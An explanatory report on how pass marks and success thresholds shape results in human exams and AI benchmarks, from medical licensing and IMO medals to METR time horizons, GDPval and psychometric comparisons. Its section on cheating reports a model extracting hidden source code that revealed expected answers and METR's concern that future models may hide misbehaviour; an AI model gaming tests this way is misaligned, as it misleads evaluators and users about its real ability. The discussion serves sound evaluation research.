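Suppose an exam has 40 questions, the pass mark is 28 (70%), and a candidate has the same chance *p* of answering each question correctly. The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of every score from 28 to 40:

chance of passing = Σ C(40, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(40 − *k*), for *k* = 28 to 40

Here C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions the candidate gets right.

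| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13% |
| 65% | 31% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 75% | 82% |
| 80% | 96% |

If the standard is a true success rate of 70%, a candidate whose true rate is 65% should fail but passes 31% of the time, and a candidate at 75% should pass but fails 18% of the time. A longer exam reduces both errors. With 200 questions and a pass mark of 140, the candidate at 65% passes about 8% of the time. Taylor and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.73 for about 50 of the shared British questions. They estimated that an exam would need 166 similar questions to reach 0.90, their benchmark for a very high-stakes test.

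Examiners who worry more about wrong passes than wrong fails can raise the pass mark. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* describes adding one standard error of measurement to the total. On the 40-question exam, this would add about three questions and raise the mark to 31. The candidate at 65% would then pass 6% of the time, but the candidate at 75% would fail 56% of the time.

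Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. If the candidate at 65% can sit three different versions of the exam, the chance of passing at least once is 68%, even with no benefit from practice. A developer who tests a model on three past papers and reports only the one it passed raises the chance of a pass in the same way.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses a stricter approach, scoring a model separately on 14 past sittings of the American exam for nuclear reactor operators without rounding any score up to the pass mark. A model with a 75% chance of answering each question correctly would have an 82% chance of passing a single 40-question sitting, but only a 6% chance of passing all 14.

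### Olympiad medals

Some exams and contests set their cutoffs by rank. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), gold, silver and bronze medals should be awarded in a ratio of about 1:2:3, and no more than half of the contestants may receive a medal unless two thirds of the jury agree. About one contestant in twelve should therefore win gold, however hard the problems are.

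The IMO jury, which consists mainly of the national team leaders, chooses the medal marks after the contest. Myers explains that since 2015 the jury has voted on the number of medals without seeing the corresponding scores, so that leaders are less likely to vote in their own team's interest (*Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, 2026). The jury gave medals to slightly more than half of the contestants in both 2025 and 2026.

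A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) required 35 of the 42 points in 2025, the equivalent of five complete solutions, and 29 in 2026. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists a student who won gold with exactly 29, from four complete solutions and one extra point.

Setting the mark by rank adjusts for a hard set of problems, but it also makes a contestant's medal depend on who else took part. That is a problem in exams for doctors, because patients need a doctor who is good enough even in a year when most candidates are weak. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* gives this dependence on other candidates as a reason why exams for doctors have moved away from setting the mark by rank.

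AI companies and others have claimed these results:

| Year and gold mark | System | Score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: 35 | Google DeepMind | 35 | IMO graders, according to the IMO's president as quoted by Google |
| 2025: 35 | OpenAI | 35 | OpenAI's own claim |
| 2026: 29 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| 2026: 29 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to a press report |
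| 2026: 29 | Four models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic | 42 | AI agents, in an investor's own test |

Dawn (2025) reported both of the 2025 results. For 2026, Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, with a flawless score. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reported perfect scores for both Chinese companies, which received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. The distinction between official and unofficial grading comes from a Romanian newspaper article, Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026). None of these reports of the 2026 results quotes a confirmation from the IMO.

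The 2025 systems scored exactly the gold mark, so their medal depended on where the jury set that mark. Myers's figures imply that at least 37 of the 72 gold medallists also scored exactly 35. (The ratio called for about 54 golds. The 72 awarded was at least as close to that as the number a mark of 36 would have given, so that number must have been 35 or fewer.) A mark of 36 would have turned more than half of the golds, and both AI results, into silvers. A score of 42 earns gold wherever the jury sets the mark, and only seven of the 666 students achieved it in 2026.

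### Models that pass professional exams

Leading models now pass medical licensing exams, often by a wide margin, according to *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of Spain's residency exam. Smaller models that hospitals could run on their own computers are less reliable.

*KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) applied the official rules of the Korean medical licensing exam to 46 models that can read both text and images. To pass, a candidate needs 60% overall and at least 40% in each section. The researchers had to leave out some questions, so they applied these percentages to the rest:

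| Type of model | Passed the 2022 exam | Passed the 2023 exam |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| General, openly available | 9 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

Only one of the nine specialised medical models passed the 2022 exam. Medical training does not always improve a model's exam results much. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports average scores on Chinese medical questions of 79.6% for a medical model and 77.7% for the general model it was built from. In the Spanish study, medical training made a model less overconfident but also less accurate.

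Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 98% on the largest part of the 2022 Korean exam and 96.5% on the same part in 2023, above any plausible pass mark. The highest pass mark that any British school set in Taylor and colleagues' study was about 73%, although that was for different questions. For leading models, the uncertainty is therefore mostly about what the exam measures rather than where the pass mark should be.

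### Why a pass licenses a person

A written exam tests a small part of what a doctor does. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists other parts, including taking a history, examining the patient, interpreting test results, communicating uncertainty and deciding with incomplete information. Licensing authorities still rely on exams, for several reasons that are sound when the candidates are people.

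One assumption behind human exams is that related skills go together. Medical students learn about heart failure from books, lectures and patients, usually in the same few years. Someone who can answer written questions about it has therefore probably also listened to a failing heart and explained the diagnosis to a patient. This lets examiners test the part that is easy to mark and treat the result as evidence of the rest.

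Some evidence links doctors' exam scores to their later conduct at work. Hope and colleagues cite research in which doctors with low scores in postgraduate exams were more likely to face sanctions later in their careers. *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* cites a similar link between low scores in practical exams and complaints to regulators. However, exam scores cannot identify most individual cases, because only a small proportion of doctors face sanctions.

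Students also face checks other than the exam. Hope and colleagues report that British medical students sit an average of about 2,000 minutes of written exams and 500 minutes of practical ones. They spend years on clinical placements, where doctors watch them work. After graduating, they are only provisionally registered and start in a supervised post, and schools tell the training programme which graduates need extra support. If a weak student passes one exam by luck, people have many other chances to notice. This is probably why large differences between schools' pass marks have not caused obvious harm. Taylor and colleagues say that nobody had raised concerns about the competence of students who only just passed.

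### Which of these reasons apply to a model

Medical students learn other skills while learning to answer questions about heart failure. A model can learn to answer those questions from text alone, so its answers are weaker evidence that it has the other skills.

A model's knowledge of a subject also depends on how much has been written about it. According to the reactor-operator study, medical and legal writing is plentiful online, while knowledge of reactor operations is mostly in regulators' and manufacturers' documents. The study's 31-billion-parameter model got only 52% of the questions right before the researchers gave it further training or access to documents. A pass in medicine is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do in a less documented field. Results can also be uneven within one exam. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 95% on the largest part of the 2023 Korean medical exam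 but 70% on a section of 20 questions.

A doctor also needs to recognise when an answer might be wrong, and ask a colleague or order another test. In the Spanish study, medical training did not make models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Those models were small enough to run on a single workstation, so the result may not hold for the leading ones.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models are not ready to assess patients without a doctor, despite near-perfect exam scores. Exam questions present the relevant facts in order, whereas patients leave out facts that a doctor has to ask about. The paper cites a trial in which people helped by language models did no better than people without AI, which suggests that a high exam score is not enough to make a model's help effective.

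The trial tests how well people and models work together, which is different from how well a model would do if it led the conversation. People may have described their symptoms badly or ignored good advice. But a service for the public would face the same problems, so the result is relevant to that use.

Other evidence shows that leading models can do more than recall answers to complete questions. Microsoft's diagnostic system had to request each finding and still outscored the physicians, but it made its requests to another language model, not to a patient.

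Law is similar. The bar exam gives candidates the facts in writing, while a lawyer has to get them from a client who may be mistaken or embarrassed. GPT-4 passed comfortably in 2023, whichever estimate of its percentile one accepts, but it had no equivalent of a law graduate's degree or of the character investigation that most American states carry out before admitting someone to practice.

The missing checks could be added. Microsoft's planned hospital study in Boston somewhat resembles supervised practice. But an employer can use evidence from supervising a person to judge that same person's work in later years. A developer can replace a model with a new version at any time, and the evidence from the old version may no longer apply.

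Wrongly passing a model could also do more damage than wrongly passing a doctor. A doctor who should have failed treats only their own patients and has colleagues with different weaknesses, whereas thousands of hospitals could be using the same model, and every copy has the same weaknesses.

### What a pass rules out

A pass is still strong evidence that a model knows a good deal of medicine in some usable form, unless it had already seen the answers. Someone guessing at random on 40 questions with five options each would get 28 or more right less than once in a billion attempts. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* accepts that a pass is evidence of knowledge, and says that the deficit in current models lies elsewhere.

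A bare pass is weaker evidence of broad knowledge than it seems, because a candidate can make up for ignorance of one topic with knowledge of others. The shared British exam questions included about 60 questions on 23 topics, or 2.6 per topic, so a student who knew nothing about one topic would lose only about 4% of the marks. Minimum marks for each section reduce this problem only slightly. The Korean radiology exam requires 40% in each subject, so a candidate can pass after getting 12 of the 20 questions on medical regulations wrong.

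A score of 98% rules out much more ignorance, since the model missed so few questions. But it still covers only the knowledge the exam tests, in the form the exam tests it. *SafeMed-R1* calls high exam accuracy necessary but not sufficient, which seems fair. A hospital can reasonably use an exam to reject models, but it needs other evidence before relying on one that passes.

Failures need checking too. *KokushiMD-10* (2025) tested 33 models on the text of 50 Japanese licensing exams, covering ten health professions over five years. Twelve passed at least one exam, but six got no questions right. Random guessing would have produced some correct answers, so those six probably failed to answer in a form the scoring system could read.

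## How does the success threshold change results in AI evaluations?

Whether a model beats people can depend on the success threshold, the score at which one attempt at one task counts as a success. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on every task, while people score 1.0 on half of the tasks and 0.3 on the rest:

| Method of counting | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Success threshold of 0.6 | 100% | 50% |
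| Success threshold of 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Average score, no threshold | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Raising the success threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 turns the model's large lead over the human baseline into a large deficit, even though the work being scored is the same. A threshold makes sense when unfinished work is worth little, as with a program that has to run, but an average makes more sense when each part has some value of its own, as with a batch of documents to translate.

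A success threshold applies to each task separately, while a pass mark applies to a candidate's total score. A model that narrowly misses the threshold on every task therefore scores zero.

### Turning a graded score into a pass or a fail

To calculate time horizons, METR has to count every attempt as a success or a failure. In HCAST, its main set of software tasks, a program gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1. Kwa and colleagues explain that for the others, METR chose a target score, which the baseliners tried to reach. METR uses the same target to decide whether a model has succeeded and whether a person's time counts towards the task's length.

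The baseliners had no target on RE-Bench's research problems and got as far as they could in eight hours. One problem was to write the fastest possible program for a calculation on a graphics chip, and another was to write software that helps GPT-3.5 solve as many of 175 programming problems as possible. METR set each problem's success threshold at the average score of the human attempts that lasted between seven and nine hours.

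An average can be a harder threshold to reach than a median. If five people score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, only two of them reach the average of 0.4, while four reach the median of 0.3. RE-Bench's baseliners could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised the human scores, and therefore the threshold.

A score below the threshold counts as zero, even if the model made partial progress. This mattered most on RE-Bench, where the models of early 2025 usually did some of the work but fell short of the human average. If the threshold is 0.40 and a model improves from 0.10 to 0.39, its success rate stays at 0%, but a further gain of 0.01 raises it to 100%. Steady improvement can look like no progress followed by a sudden jump.

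When Kwa and colleagues tried keeping the graded scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They think this method makes better use of the RE-Bench results but overstates recent models' horizons, because a model can average half marks more easily than it can match people half of the time. It probably overstates the trend too, since longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores.

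### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and an automatic grader runs tests to see whether it works. In March 2026 METR published a study of whether the projects' maintainers would accept such changes.

Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 solutions by five models, covering 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers which solutions people had written. They either accepted each one or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them that the code had passed automatic tests and asked them to overlook it if the code came without tests of its own, which favoured the models.

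The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. METR treated this as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary and corrected the models' results for it:

corrected acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with an acceptance rate of 34% therefore gets a corrected rate of 50%. On average, the models' corrected acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their pass rates on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without the correction. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' solutions passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. METR counted solutions that failed the tests as rejected, which seems reasonable because it checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had failed a valid solution.

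The correction assumes that maintainers reject good code equally often whether a person or a model wrote it. They may have recognised some of the human solutions, which were already part of their projects. If so, 68% is too high and the correction is too small. The 68% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 solutions. Its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would be about 16 to 30 points, so chance in the human sample cannot explain all of it.

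METR also tried a lower threshold, counting a solution as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human solutions met this threshold. The uncorrected gap between tests and maintainers fell from 35 points to 24, so roughly a third of the original gap came from solutions that needed only a little more work.

The choice between tests and maintainers had a large effect on the models' 50% time horizons:

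| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers' decisions. METR found that GPT-5's code was much lower in quality than code from Anthropic's models, and the tests do not measure code quality. Each model's horizon is a rough estimate because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and METR considers only the overall drop reliable. METR also found weak evidence that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard.

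These results do not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Clearer instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers' threshold is the right one for a project that wants to accept a model's code as it stands, but passing the tests may be enough for a developer who plans to revise the code.

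When the threshold depends on judgement, it also matters who scores the solutions. In their earlier experiment with METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues had several people score the same solutions. The maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for outside contractors.

### When the model cheats

Researchers also have to decide how to treat an attempt that reaches the target by breaking the rules. METR (2026) had to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

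METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how researchers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, failing honestly twice and cheating four times. Its success rate is 40% if researchers count the cheats as failures, 80% if they count them as successes, and 67% (four out of six) if they discard them. Had the model been honest every time, its rate would have been between 40% and 80%, depending on how many of those four attempts would have succeeded without cheating.

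Counting attempts where the model cheated as failures suits a claim about what users will get, because a user who asked for working code has not received it if the model cheated. But it may understate what the model could do if it followed the rules. Discarding those attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. A model may cheat mainly when it is stuck, in which case the remaining attempts overstate its ability. For Sol, discarding them also left no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval is so wide.

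The usual method gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would be nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it does not trust its tasks to measure horizons over 16 hours.

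People also cheat, and METR screened out human attempts that used banned AI tools. A comparison of success rates would favour people if researchers discarded human attempts that involved cheating but counted a model's as failures.

Any cheating that METR misses counts as a success and raises the time horizon. METR worries that future models may learn to hide misbehaviour, so a fall in the detected rate of cheating would not necessarily mean that the scores were more trustworthy.

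### GDPval: a professional's work as the threshold

In *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a model succeeds if an expert thinks its work is at least as good as a professional's. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a report, spreadsheet or presentation. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the published results come from 220 of those tasks.

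For each task, a different expert in the same occupation saw the request and ranked the model's work against a professional's, without being told which was which. Ranking took over an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, for nine comparisons per task. The comparison was not perfectly blind. Grok, for example, sometimes mentioned its own name.

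The result of each comparison is a win, a tie or a loss for the model. OpenAI's headline figure adds wins and ties together. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both this figure and the win rate, and uses the win rate by default in its own chart. The choice can decide whether a model seems to have passed the professionals. Suppose it wins 35% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 45%:

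| Method of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Wins only | 35% |
| Wins plus half of the ties | 45% |
| Wins plus ties | 55% |

Experts preferred the professional's work more often than the model's, but the headline figure is above 50% because it counts ties as wins for the model. By this method, two equally good workers who tie 20% of the time would each get 60%, so parity is at 50% plus half the tie rate. If ties counted as half a win, parity would always be at 50%.

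The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. It lost the other 52.4%, so the professionals beat it more often than it beat them, however many comparisons were ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports win-or-tie rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 lost 17% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless at least 66% were ties. OpenAI ran the evaluation and has an interest in the result, though its original paper ranked a competitor's model first.

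The threshold is less precise than these percentages suggest, because pairs of expert graders agreed 71% of the time. The comparison also combines accuracy with appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude's win rate as 14% for plain text, compared with 45% to 48% for spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because different occupations produce different kinds of file.

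GPT-5's success rate is much higher if its work only has to be usable, rather than better than a professional's. Its win rate was 39.0%. Other experts reviewed work that had lost and judged about 29% of it unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. They judged about 48% acceptable but not as good as the professional's, and 23% better than the professional's. If the other 61% of GPT-5's work all lost, about 82% of its work was usable and nearly 2% would have been catastrophic. Nobody rated the professionals' work in the same way, so these figures cannot show whether people make fewer serious mistakes.

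The threshold also affects how much time a model saves. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a person, who took 404 minutes on average, but an expert took 109 minutes to check the model's work. If the expert redoes everything that doesn't beat a professional's version, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If the expert redoes only the 18% or so that is unusable, the same calculation gives a process about 2.2 times as fast.

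More recent results often omit the comparison with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for Sol and its smaller versions, reports an Elo rating on GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by the company Artificial Analysis. The gap between two models' Elo ratings predicts how often graders will prefer one model's work to the other's. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Under the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's about 82% of the time. No person has a rating on that scale, so the ratings don't show how either model compares with a professional.

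### Thresholds in safety reports

AI developers also use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The most serious level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is Critical. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach this level for AI self-improvement and would not make fully automated AI research possible. People are the implicit reference here, because fully automated research would no longer need them.

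A time horizon seems a natural measure for such a threshold, since it expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, a low-risk improvement on previous models. In its report, it estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of the range matters most for a safety claim.

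METR could not draw the same reassurance from Sol's results, so it based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The argument is reasonable, but it compares Sol with other models rather than with people. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it understood this review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

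OpenAI's launch announcement says GPT-5.6 is also below Critical in biology and cybersecurity. Its explanation is criterion-referenced. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's tests suggest the model is better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at reliably attacking well-defended systems from start to finish without human help. In biology, they suggest it cannot provide everything needed to create a highly dangerous new threat. The announcement does not compare the model with a sample of experts or give a score that would have crossed either threshold.

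Neither METR's summary nor OpenAI's announcement describes a procedure for deciding where Critical begins. A panel could use the Angoff method from professional exams, estimating how a barely Critical model, rather than a barely competent candidate, would perform. The estimates would be harder to make than in medicine, where examiners have taught many barely competent students, because the judges would have little or no experience of barely Critical models.

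### False alarms and misses

A threshold that is too low causes false alarms, in which a developer restricts a model that is not dangerous. One that is too high causes misses. If *p* is the chance that a model really is dangerous, the expected cost of restricting it is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of leaving it unrestricted is *p* × the cost of a miss. Restricting the model is better when:

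*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%. A developer who waits until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if its time horizon is above 40 hours, and considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. It would then act if the chance of danger were above 10%. If cheating counts as failure, the upper end of Sol's 95% interval is 40 hours, so the chance that its horizon is longer is roughly 2.5% and the developer would not act. If cheating attempts are discarded, the best estimate is 71 hours, so the chance is above 50% and the developer would act. The decision would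 depend on how cheating is scored, so the developer would need to choose the scoring rule before seeing the results.

False alarms also do harm. OpenAI argues that blocking too many cybersecurity requests is itself a security risk, because it can stop defenders from testing and repairing their systems while attackers use other models. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to avoid blocking its customers, but the argument is sound. OpenAI says that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and that they can interfere with harmless work. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which makes each false alarm less disruptive and a lower threshold easier to justify.

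The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the developer responds. Extra monitoring is far less disruptive than cancelling a release, so a developer can reasonably start monitoring at a much lower chance of danger than it would need to cancel the release.

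## Do the same tasks measure the same ability in people and models?

Similar total scores do not show that a test measures the same ability in people and models. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues report that students averaged 71% and a group of chatbots averaged 76% on a 22-question high-school chemistry test. But on one question, 92% of the students' answers were correct, compared with only 48% of the chatbots'. On another, the students scored 48% and the chatbots 98%.

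A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. A question breaks this rule if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, which psychologists call differential item functioning (DIF). For example, a wordy mathematics question may be harder for people still learning the language, even if they are just as good at mathematics. A gap in average scores is not in itself DIF, because one group may have more of the ability.

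### What people and models need to share a scale

Item response theory is the usual way to make this precise. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. In the two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Someone one unit more able has a 73% chance if *a* is 1 and an 88% chance if *a* is 2. The Rasch model, which examiners use in the bookmark method, is the special case where *a* is the same for every question.

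For people and models to share a scale, each question must have the same *a* and *b* for both. A single ability, θ, must also explain the answers, so that once we know a test-taker's θ, knowing whether the test-taker is a person or a model does not help predict the next answer.

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests, describes a weaker form of invariance, called metric invariance. Questions must be equally closely related to the ability in both groups, but they can be easier for one of them. This is enough to compare differences within each group, but a human baseline compares levels between groups, so it needs the stronger form.

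If most questions on a test work the same way for people and models, a researcher can use those questions as anchors and remove or adjust the rest. But if every question is harder for one group by the same amount, no analysis of the scores can distinguish this from lower ability. For example, a model that received a whole test as blurred images would seem to be bad at the subject.

### Equal totals, different abilities

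Suppose a test has equal numbers of two types of question:

| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The matching totals do not show that the model has the ability of a typical person. If we set *a* to 1 and the typical person's ability to 0, the people's results give type A questions a difficulty of −1.39 and type B questions a difficulty of 0.41. The model's estimated ability is then −1.79 based on type A and +1.79 based on type B. If people's abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, these estimates put the model at the 4th and 96th percentiles, respectively.

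Whether the person or the model does better therefore depends on the test's mix of questions. If 80% of the questions are type A, the person scores 72% and the model 48%. If 20% are type A, the scores are reversed, even though neither the person's ability nor the model's has changed.

### Evidence that people and models find the same tasks hard

For METR's time horizons, Kwa and colleagues took their formula from item response theory, but they used the logarithm of the time a task takes people as its difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the models' answers. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The correlation of −0.91 between human time and models' average success is good evidence that they usually are.

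Romero and colleagues, who built the world-population scale, argue that people's and models' errors are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty. They cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, in which models' success on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams fell along a smooth logistic curve as the tasks became harder.

The correlation in METR's data is less impressive than it looks, because the tasks range in length from about a second to 30 hours. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate choosing a file name from fixing a subtle bug in a large program. Averaging results across models also strengthens the correlation by removing each model's quirks. Kwa and colleagues say most of the tasks require no visual skills, which suits models.

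They also calculated how much better or worse each model did on each task than the task's human time predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between models, so models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. This suggests that some kinds of difficulty are common among models but not shared by people. Errors in the human times could explain part of the correlation, because a task with an overestimated time would seem surprisingly easy for every model.

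### Where difficulty is not shared

Perception is the clearest exception. In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR reported that horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on these tasks. METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Later models may see better, but for these 2025 models, a single "human-level" horizon for all kinds of work would have been badly misleading.

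The same note, by a METR researcher, mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a reasonable guide to the hours a job takes. The researcher says he doesn't know why.

"Messy" tasks are harder for models than you would expect from how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues estimate that each complication lowers a model's success rate by about 8 percentage points. If two tasks both take people an hour but one has five more complications, a model's success rate could be 40 points lower on that one. On tasks under an hour, however, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for messier and tidier tasks alike. So messiness seems to lower models' performance relative to people without much affecting how fast models improve.

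Models also make mistakes on questions that almost everyone finds easy. Besides the smooth curve that Romero and colleagues cite, Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough for the models to be free of errors. The models they tested are now old, but the result matters for how researchers fit these curves. In the two-parameter model, success approaches 100% as questions get easier. If a model has occasional lapses at every level, the formula needs a ceiling:

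P = *u* / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If *u* is 0.95, the model fails at least one in 20 of the easiest questions. Its chance of completing 20 easy steps without a mistake is then at most 36%. A person with the same overall score who makes mistakes only on hard questions would almost always complete all 20 steps.

### Direct tests on exam questions

Zeinfeld and colleagues' study is one of the few to test people and chatbots for DIF directly. It used the chemistry test, taken by 931 students, and 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 candidates. The researchers tested six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each chatbot received each test as a PDF and answered it 20 times, giving 120 sets of answers per test.

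For each question, the researchers measured ability by the score on all the other questions, *R*. They then fitted this model:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*G* + β₃(*R* × *G*)

*G* is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If β₂ is not zero, the question is harder for one group than for the other at the same ability, like a difference in *b*. If β₃ is not zero, the size of the gap depends on ability, like a difference in *a*. A question was flagged only if the difference was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

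| Test | Easier for chatbots | Harder for chatbots | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, 22 questions | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Entrance exam, 40 questions | 6 | 4 | 30 |

To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. In these repeats, the analysis never flagged a question on the entrance exam, but it was unreliable for three questions on the chemistry test. One of those three is among the ten questions in the table, so the other nine flags appear reliable.

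Two chemistry experts then studied the flagged questions. Several that were easier for chatbots included wrong answers designed to attract students with a common misconception. One involved a metal whose mass seems to change in a reaction. Students tended to think only about the metal, while the chatbots' answers accounted for the whole system, in which the total mass stays the same. Other questions that were easier for chatbots required following fixed rules, for example to work out which substance loses electrons.

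Some of the questions that were harder for chatbots had diagrams that leave out the water molecules in a solution, which students had learned to read. Another question required the student to realise that gas volumes "measured under the same conditions" can stand in for amounts of gas. The experts also blamed long calculations, where one mistake makes the later steps wrong. They did not examine the unflagged questions, which may have had similar features.

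Across the 22 chemistry questions, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' published success rates is about −0.07, so how hard students found a question was almost no help in predicting how hard the chatbots would find it. METR's correlation is much stronger, partly because its tasks cover a far wider range of difficulty and involve few images.

The study's sample is closer to six test-takers than 120, because 20 answers from one chatbot are not like answers from 20 students. The study also combined old and new chatbots, whose scores formed two separate clusters, so a 48% success rate on a question could mean that the newer chatbots usually got it right and the older ones usually didn't. Some of the newer chatbots' high scores could also come from having seen the questions in training.

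Other studies find limited overlap between the exam questions that are hard for people and those that are hard for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* tested 18 models on questions in reading, American history and economics. The models' answers matched people's most closely in reading, but the correlations were not very strong, and the paper advises against using models in place of people to try out new exams.

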